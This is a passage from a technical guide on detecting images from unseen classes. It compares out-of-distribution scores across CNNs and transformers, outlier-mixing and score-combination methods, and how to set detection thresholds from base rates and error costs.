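6. Set the threshold from the expected share of new inputs and the cost of each kind of error.

GEN (generalized entropy) sums $p^\gamma(1-p)^\gamma$ over the highest class probabilities, and a higher total means a less familiar image. If the top class has a probability of 0.9 and one other class has the remaining 0.1, GEN with $\gamma=0.5$ is 0.6. If fifty classes share the remaining 0.1 equally, GEN is 2.5. MSP is 0.9 in both cases. In Kim and Yoon's tests, GEN had a higher AUROC than MSP in seven of eight comparisons on SSB-hard, NINCO and the two CIFAR pairs.

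The first step divides the held-out classes because choosing the best of many scores on one test overstates how well that score performs. With 200 new images, an FPR95 of 60% has a standard error of about 3.5 points, so the best of several equally good scores will probably look better than it is. The uncertainty is larger than this because a detector tends to miss images of the same class together.

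### Which scores lead as the shift grows

The best kind of score depends on the network and the size of the shift. In the 2026 revision of their study, Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier compared 22 scores on 280 VGG-13 networks and 40 fine-tuned vision transformers, with known classes from CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-100 with 20 broad classes, and Tiny ImageNet. They grouped the new datasets by CLIP distance and, for each group, listed the scores that a statistical test could not distinguish from the best one. The table shows the scores listed most often.

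| Network | Near | Mid | Far |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VGG-13 | Energy, maximum logit, NNGuide | Max-Cosine, fDBD, energy | Max-Cosine, fDBD, NNGuide |
| Fine-tuned ViT | No clear leader; includes PCA reconstruction error, ViM and Mahalanobis++ | Kernel PCA reconstruction error | pNML, residual, ViM |

fDBD averages the distances from an image's features to the boundaries between the predicted class and every other class, then divides by the distance to the global mean. PCA reconstruction error is much like the residual, and its kernel version allows a curved subspace. pNML estimates how easily one more training example could change the prediction.

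Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier classify energy and maximum logit as margin-based scores. Both scores grow with the length of the feature vector, so an image far from the training classes can be scored as familiar if its vector is unusually long. Max-Cosine and fDBD depend much less on length, which may explain why they do better as the shift grows.

This progression doesn't appear on the transformers, whose features had collapsed much less. One collapse measure compares the class means with the classifier's weights, where 0 means perfect alignment and 2 means none. It was between 0.03 and 0.13 for VGG-13 but between 0.85 and 1.27 for the transformers. Scores that use a weight vector to represent its class are therefore less suitable for the transformers.

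The new images in this study are all scenes, house numbers or textures. "Near" means the closest of these collections, so the rankings are little evidence of how well detectors would catch a new bird species or aircraft model. They do support trying logit scores first on a convolutional network and including reconstruction scores on a transformer.

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier also projected the features onto the main components of the known training images before scoring them. On VGG-13, this improved Mahalanobis distance in 50 of 64 comparisons. So some of the harm from irrelevant directions can be avoided without new images, though the improved distance still wasn't among the leading scores.

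### Predicting a shortlist from collapse measurements

If the best score depends on the geometry of the features, measuring that geometry might show which scores to try. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier tested this with eight measurements, all computed on the training images or the classifier's weights. Six of them describe symmetry. With $\tilde\mu_c$ as the class mean measured from the global mean, the three for the class means are

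$$\frac{\operatorname{Std}_c\|\tilde\mu_c\|}{\operatorname{Avg}_c\|\tilde\mu_c\|},\qquad \operatorname{Std}_{c\neq c'}\cos(\tilde\mu_c,\tilde\mu_{c'}),\qquad \operatorname{Avg}_{c\neq c'}\Big|\cos(\tilde\mu_c,\tilde\mu_{c'})+\tfrac{1}{C-1}\Big|$$

Three formulas measure how much the lengths of the class means vary, how much the angles between them vary, and how far those angles are from the widest possible arrangement. The same formulas apply to the weight vectors. The other two measurements are NC1 divided by the number of classes and the alignment between the weights and the class means.

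The prediction works as follows:

1. Compute the eight measurements, $\phi$, for every VGG-13 network, and rescale them to a common range.
2. For each score $m$, record whether it was among the leaders for that kind of network on near, mid and far sets.
3. Fit a logistic regression for each score, which estimates the probability that it is a leader:
$$p_m(\phi)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\beta_m\cdot\phi+\beta_{m,0})}}$$
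4. Measure $\phi$ on a new network, and shortlist every score with $p_m\ge 0.5$.

The fitting uses results on new images for the VGG-13 networks, but none for the network that needs a detector. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier tested the shortlists on 56 ResNet-18 networks. They measured error with AUGRC, the share of images that the detector wrongly accepts, averaged over all thresholds. The regret is the lowest AUGRC among the shortlisted scores minus the lowest among all 22 scores.

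| Choice | Regret, near | Regret, mid | Regret, far |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always Max-Cosine, the best fixed choice | 2.08 | 3.56 | 2.57 |
| Random shortlist of the same size | 1.46 | 1.38 | 1.43 |
| Predicted shortlist | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.50 |

The predicted shortlist has 55% less regret than the best fixed choice on near sets, 75% less on mid sets and 80% less on far ones. But it contains about eight scores, and the regret counts only the best of them, which nobody can identify without testing on new images. A random shortlist of eight has the same advantage and achieves more than half of each reduction. Compared with random shortlists, the predicted one has 36% less regret on near and mid sets and 65% less on far ones.

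The result is weaker still for feature-geometry detectors on near sets. When Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier allowed only feature-based scores, the predicted shortlist had a higher regret (1.76) than always using Max-Cosine (1.58). On less similar networks, including fine-tuned vision transformers and 47 ImageNet networks, random shortlists of the same size did about as well as the predicted ones. Collapse measurements can therefore shorten the list of scores to test on a related convolutional network, but they don't replace a test on held-out classes.

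### Near-set rankings under OpenOOD v1.5

OpenOOD v1.5 makes results from different detectors comparable by fixing the known classes, the near and far test sets, and the images used for tuning. The table shows near-set AUROC from Kim and Yoon's 2026 comparison.

| Network and known classes | New classes | MSP | GEN | SCALE | MahaVar | Highest of all |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | SSB-hard | 72.2% | 72.2% | 77.2% | 68.7% | AdaSCALE-L, 78.2% |
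| ResNet-50, ImageNet | NINCO | 80.0% | 81.8% | 85.3% | 84.4% | SCALE, 85.3% |
| Swin-B, ImageNet | SSB-hard | 71.3% | 74.2% | 56.0% | 77.3% | MahaVar, 77.3% |
| Swin-B, ImageNet | NINCO | 78.4% | 83.0% | 62.5% | 88.8% | MahaVar, 88.8% |
| ViT-B, ImageNet | SSB-hard | 69.0% | 69.7% | 56.8% | 73.1% | MahaVar, 73.1% |
| ViT-B, ImageNet | NINCO | 78.1% | 81.4% | 61.3% | 87.5% | MahaVar, 87.5% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 86.1% | 85.8% | 80.3% | 87.7% | Nearest neighbour, 88.7% |
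| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 78.5% | 79.3% | 79.2% | 76.4% | GEN, 79.3% |

SCALE multiplies all the features by one number before computing the energy score:

$$h'=h\cdot\exp\!\left(\frac{\sum_i h_i}{\sum_{i:\,h_i>\tau}h_i}\right)$$

Here $\tau$ is a high percentile of the image's own feature values. AdaSCALE-L adjusts that percentile for each image. SCALE beats MSP by about five points on both near sets with the ResNet-50, but loses by more than 15 with Swin-B. This is probably because a ResNet's features are never negative, so the ratio of the two sums measures how concentrated the activity is. A transformer's features can be negative, in which case the ratio no longer measures concentration.

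The ResNet-50 results agree with the finding that logit-based scores lead on near sets for convolutional networks. MahaVar leads on the two transformers, and most of its advantage over MSP comes from the normalized Mahalanobis distance it builds on. The CIFAR-10 ranking depends on the metric. Nearest-neighbour distance has the highest AUROC, but NNGuide has the lowest FPR95 on CIFAR-100, 53.4% against 55.1%.

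Kim and Yoon's ranking includes their own detector. For ImageNet, the tuning images come from OpenImage-O, which the benchmark counts as far from the training classes, so every score with an adjustable setting is tuned for far inputs. Someone who expects near classes should tune on held-out near classes instead.

SCALE is a reasonable first feature score on a ResNet, and Mahalanobis++ is a reasonable first one on a transformer. Neither is safe without the near test, since MahaVar does worse than MSP in two of the eight rows and SCALE does worse than MSP in five.

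### Adding information from outside the known classes

Even the best scores in the table accept more than half of the near images at the usual threshold. If the classifier lacks the relevant information, or if Li and colleagues are right that such scores measure the wrong thing, a detector needs additional information, which can come from unrelated images, examples of new inputs or a network with much broader training.

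#### Outlier images mixed with known ones

In *Mixture Outlier Exposure*, Zhang, Inkawhich and colleagues (2021) found that outlier exposure hardly helps with fine-grained classes. They trained ResNet-50 networks on aircraft, cars, butterflies and birds, using web photographs as outliers. When they plotted the features, the outliers surrounded the images from other datasets but didn't reach the held-out classes, many of which lay close to or inside the clusters of known classes.

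Their method, MixOE, fills that region by mixing each outlier with a known image:

$$\tilde x=\lambda\,x_{\text{known}}+(1-\lambda)\,x_{\text{outlier}},\qquad \tilde y=\lambda\,y_{\text{known}}+(1-\lambda)\,u$$

Here $u$ gives every known class the same probability. With 150 known classes, an equal mix should get a confidence of 50.3%, and a pure outlier 0.7%. The network therefore learns to lower its confidence gradually as an image becomes less like a known class. A second version pastes a patch of one image into the other instead of blending them.

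The table shows FPR95 for the pasting version, averaged over three choices of held-out classes. The far images come from the other three datasets.

| Dataset | Near, MSP | Near, outlier exposure | Near, MixOE | Far, MSP | Far, outlier exposure | Far, MixOE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Aircraft | 79% | 80% | 71% | 29% | 1% | 1% |
| Cars | 44% | 48% | 31% | 13% | under 1% | under 1% |
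| Butterflies | 67% | 69% | 60% | 12% | 7% | 6% |
| Birds | 78% | 79% | 73% | 31% | 2% | 8% |

Plain outlier exposure nearly solves the far tests on three of the four datasets but slightly worsens results on every near test. MixOE improves results on all four near tests, but it still accepts most of the new aircraft, butterflies and birds. It also raised accuracy on the known classes by 1.1 points on average, perhaps because mixtures close to a known image act as extra training data. It needs only ten more epochs of training and at most 70,000 outlier images.

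Mixing known images only with each other also helped on the near sets, but less. Adding this mixing to plain outlier exposure lowered accuracy by up to 10% and could make detection of near classes 20% worse than with MSP. Zhang and colleagues explain that the two methods then assign conflicting targets to images with similar features.

The outliers must not include the test classes. An earlier study used labelled ImageNet images as outliers and tested on birds and dogs, which ImageNet also contains. To avoid this, Zhang and colleagues removed 491,000 pictures related to aircraft, cars, butterflies or birds. However, their networks started from ImageNet weights, so pretraining may still have included some of the held-out species.

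#### Combining scores for species recognition

If examples of likely new inputs are available, a second classifier can learn how to combine several scores. *COOD*, by Hogeweg, Gangireddy and colleagues, does this for networks that identify animals and plants in field photographs. It computes 19 measures for each image, including class probabilities, distances to neighbours and reconstruction errors. One measure counts the steps in the biological classification between the linear layer's label and the label of the nearest training images. If one label is a plant and the other a bird, the image is suspicious. A random forest, which averages many decision trees, combines the 19 measures into one score.

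One of the networks distinguishes 972 groups of Norwegian vertebrates. The table shows the share of images each detector flags when its threshold rejects 1% of correctly labelled known images.

| Images | MSP | COOD |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Vertebrates not found in Norway (near) | 28.7% | 65.7% |
| Other Norwegian species (mid) | 57.7% | 91.3% |
| ImageNet images without organisms (far) | 55.3% | 94.6% |
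| Known animals with a confident and badly wrong label | 8.1% | 15.1% |
| Other mislabelled known animals | 35.3% | 36.3% |

At a strict threshold, COOD detects more than twice as many near images as MSP. The near test has only 230 images, so the 95% interval for COOD's 65.7% detection rate runs from about 60% to 72%. COOD's random forest was also trained on other images from the same three collections, which gives it some of an oracle's unfair advantage. Measuring how much of the gain remains without that advantage would require leaving a whole collection out of training.

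Hogeweg and colleagues found that measures that performed poorly alone could still be useful in combination. For the vertebrates, however, class probabilities contributed most. Adding feature scores to a good output score therefore seems wiser than replacing it with them.

#### Vision-language detectors

The survey *Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) sorts vision-language detectors by how many labelled images they need: none, a few per class, or the full training set. Detectors that need none are useful for someone who has class names but little data.

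In 2025 tests on near classes, the AUROC of vision-language models ranged from 91.5% for ClusterMine on ImageNet-OOD to 56.4% for the best detector on satellite photographs. These models are therefore worth testing on everyday objects, but a specialized problem may need training specific to it.

These models have probably already seen labelled pictures of many "new" classes. A test on such classes measures how well a detector recognizes that a familiar thing is not on a given list. That is enough if the new inputs it will meet in use are also common on the web. But a factory that expects unreleased parts, or a biologist looking for undescribed species, needs to know how the detector handles things that nobody had named when the model was trained. Private photographs or products released after the model's training are a better test for this, because prior exposure is hard to rule out otherwise.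 Bitterwolf and colleagues could check its effect for ImageNet-21K, but doing so for billions of captions is much harder.

Pretraining can also make detection harder. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier suggest that when a network pretrained on dogs, foxes, wolves and coyotes is fine-tuned with only "dog" as a class, the region for "dog" may grow to include the other three. The new classifier would then label wolves as dogs, even though the pretraining data included wolves.

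### Choosing the threshold

The share of a detector's flags that are correct depends on how common new classes are, not only on its FPR95. Suppose a detector with an FPR95 of 60% receives 10,000 images, of which 100 (1%) are from new classes. It accepts 60 of the new images and flags 40. It also flags 5% of the 9,900 known images, which is 495. Only 40 of the 535 flags, or 7.5%, are correct.

In general, if $\pi$ is the share of new images, $T$ the share of new images flagged and $F$ the share of known images flagged, the share of correct flags is

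$$\frac{\pi T}{\pi T+(1-\pi)F}$$

If 10% of the images were from new classes, 400 of 850 flags would be correct, or 47%. If 0.1% were from new classes, 4 of about 504 flags would be correct, or 0.8%.

If the scores of known and new images follow normal distributions with the same spread, an FPR95 of 60% means their averages are 1.39 standard deviations apart, which corresponds to an AUROC of about 84%. The table uses this assumption to give the expected numbers for the same 10,000 images at different thresholds.

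| Share of known images accepted | Known images flagged | New images flagged | New images accepted | Flags that are right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 99.9% | 9.9 | 4.5 | 95.5 | 31% |
| 99% | 99 | 17.5 | 82.5 | 15% |
| 95% | 495 | 40 | 60 | 7.5% |
| 90% | 990 | 54 | 46 | 5.2% |
| 80% | 1,980 | 71 | 29 | 3.5% |

No row is good, and a better threshold can't fix that because it only exchanges one kind of error for the other. The best row depends on how much worse it is to accept a new image than to review a known one needlessly. If it is ten times as bad, the errors at the 95% threshold are equivalent to 495 + 600 = 1,095 needless reviews, compared with 1,000 with no detector. The 99% threshold is slightly better than either, at 924. If it is a hundred times as bad, the 80% threshold is the best in the table, at about 4,900, compared with 6,495 for the 95% threshold and 10,000 for no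 detector.

Real scores may not follow normal distributions, so it is better to measure the error at several thresholds. On the near food items in ICONIC-444, GRAM detected 64.3% at the 95% threshold and 45.4% at the 99% threshold. If 1% of items were new, moving to the stricter threshold would raise the share of flags that are correct from about 11% to 31%.

COOD's threshold rejects 1% of the *correctly labelled* known images, but it also rejects many mislabelled ones, so it flagged 4.3% of all known images in the test on Norwegian vertebrates. Among 10,000 images with 1% from near new classes, it would flag about 66 images of new species and 426 of known ones, so 13% of the flags would be on new species. About 340 of the 426 known images would have a wrong label. Most of the flags would not help someone looking only for new species, but 83% would be useful to someone who wants to catch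 wrong labels of any kind.

The threshold should be set on images of known classes that neither the classifier nor the detector has used. The features of training images lie unusually close to their class means, so a threshold set on them would flag too many other known images. With only 1,000 unused images, the 99% threshold depends on the ten least familiar, and the true share of known images flagged could easily be anywhere from 0.4% to 1.6%, or about 40 to 160 false alarms among 9,900 known images.

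These images should also come from the cameras and conditions the detector will be used with, since a change in appearance alone can make it flag many more known images. If the detector later flags well over the expected number of images, either new classes have become more common or the known ones now look different. Checking a random sample of the flagged images will usually show which.
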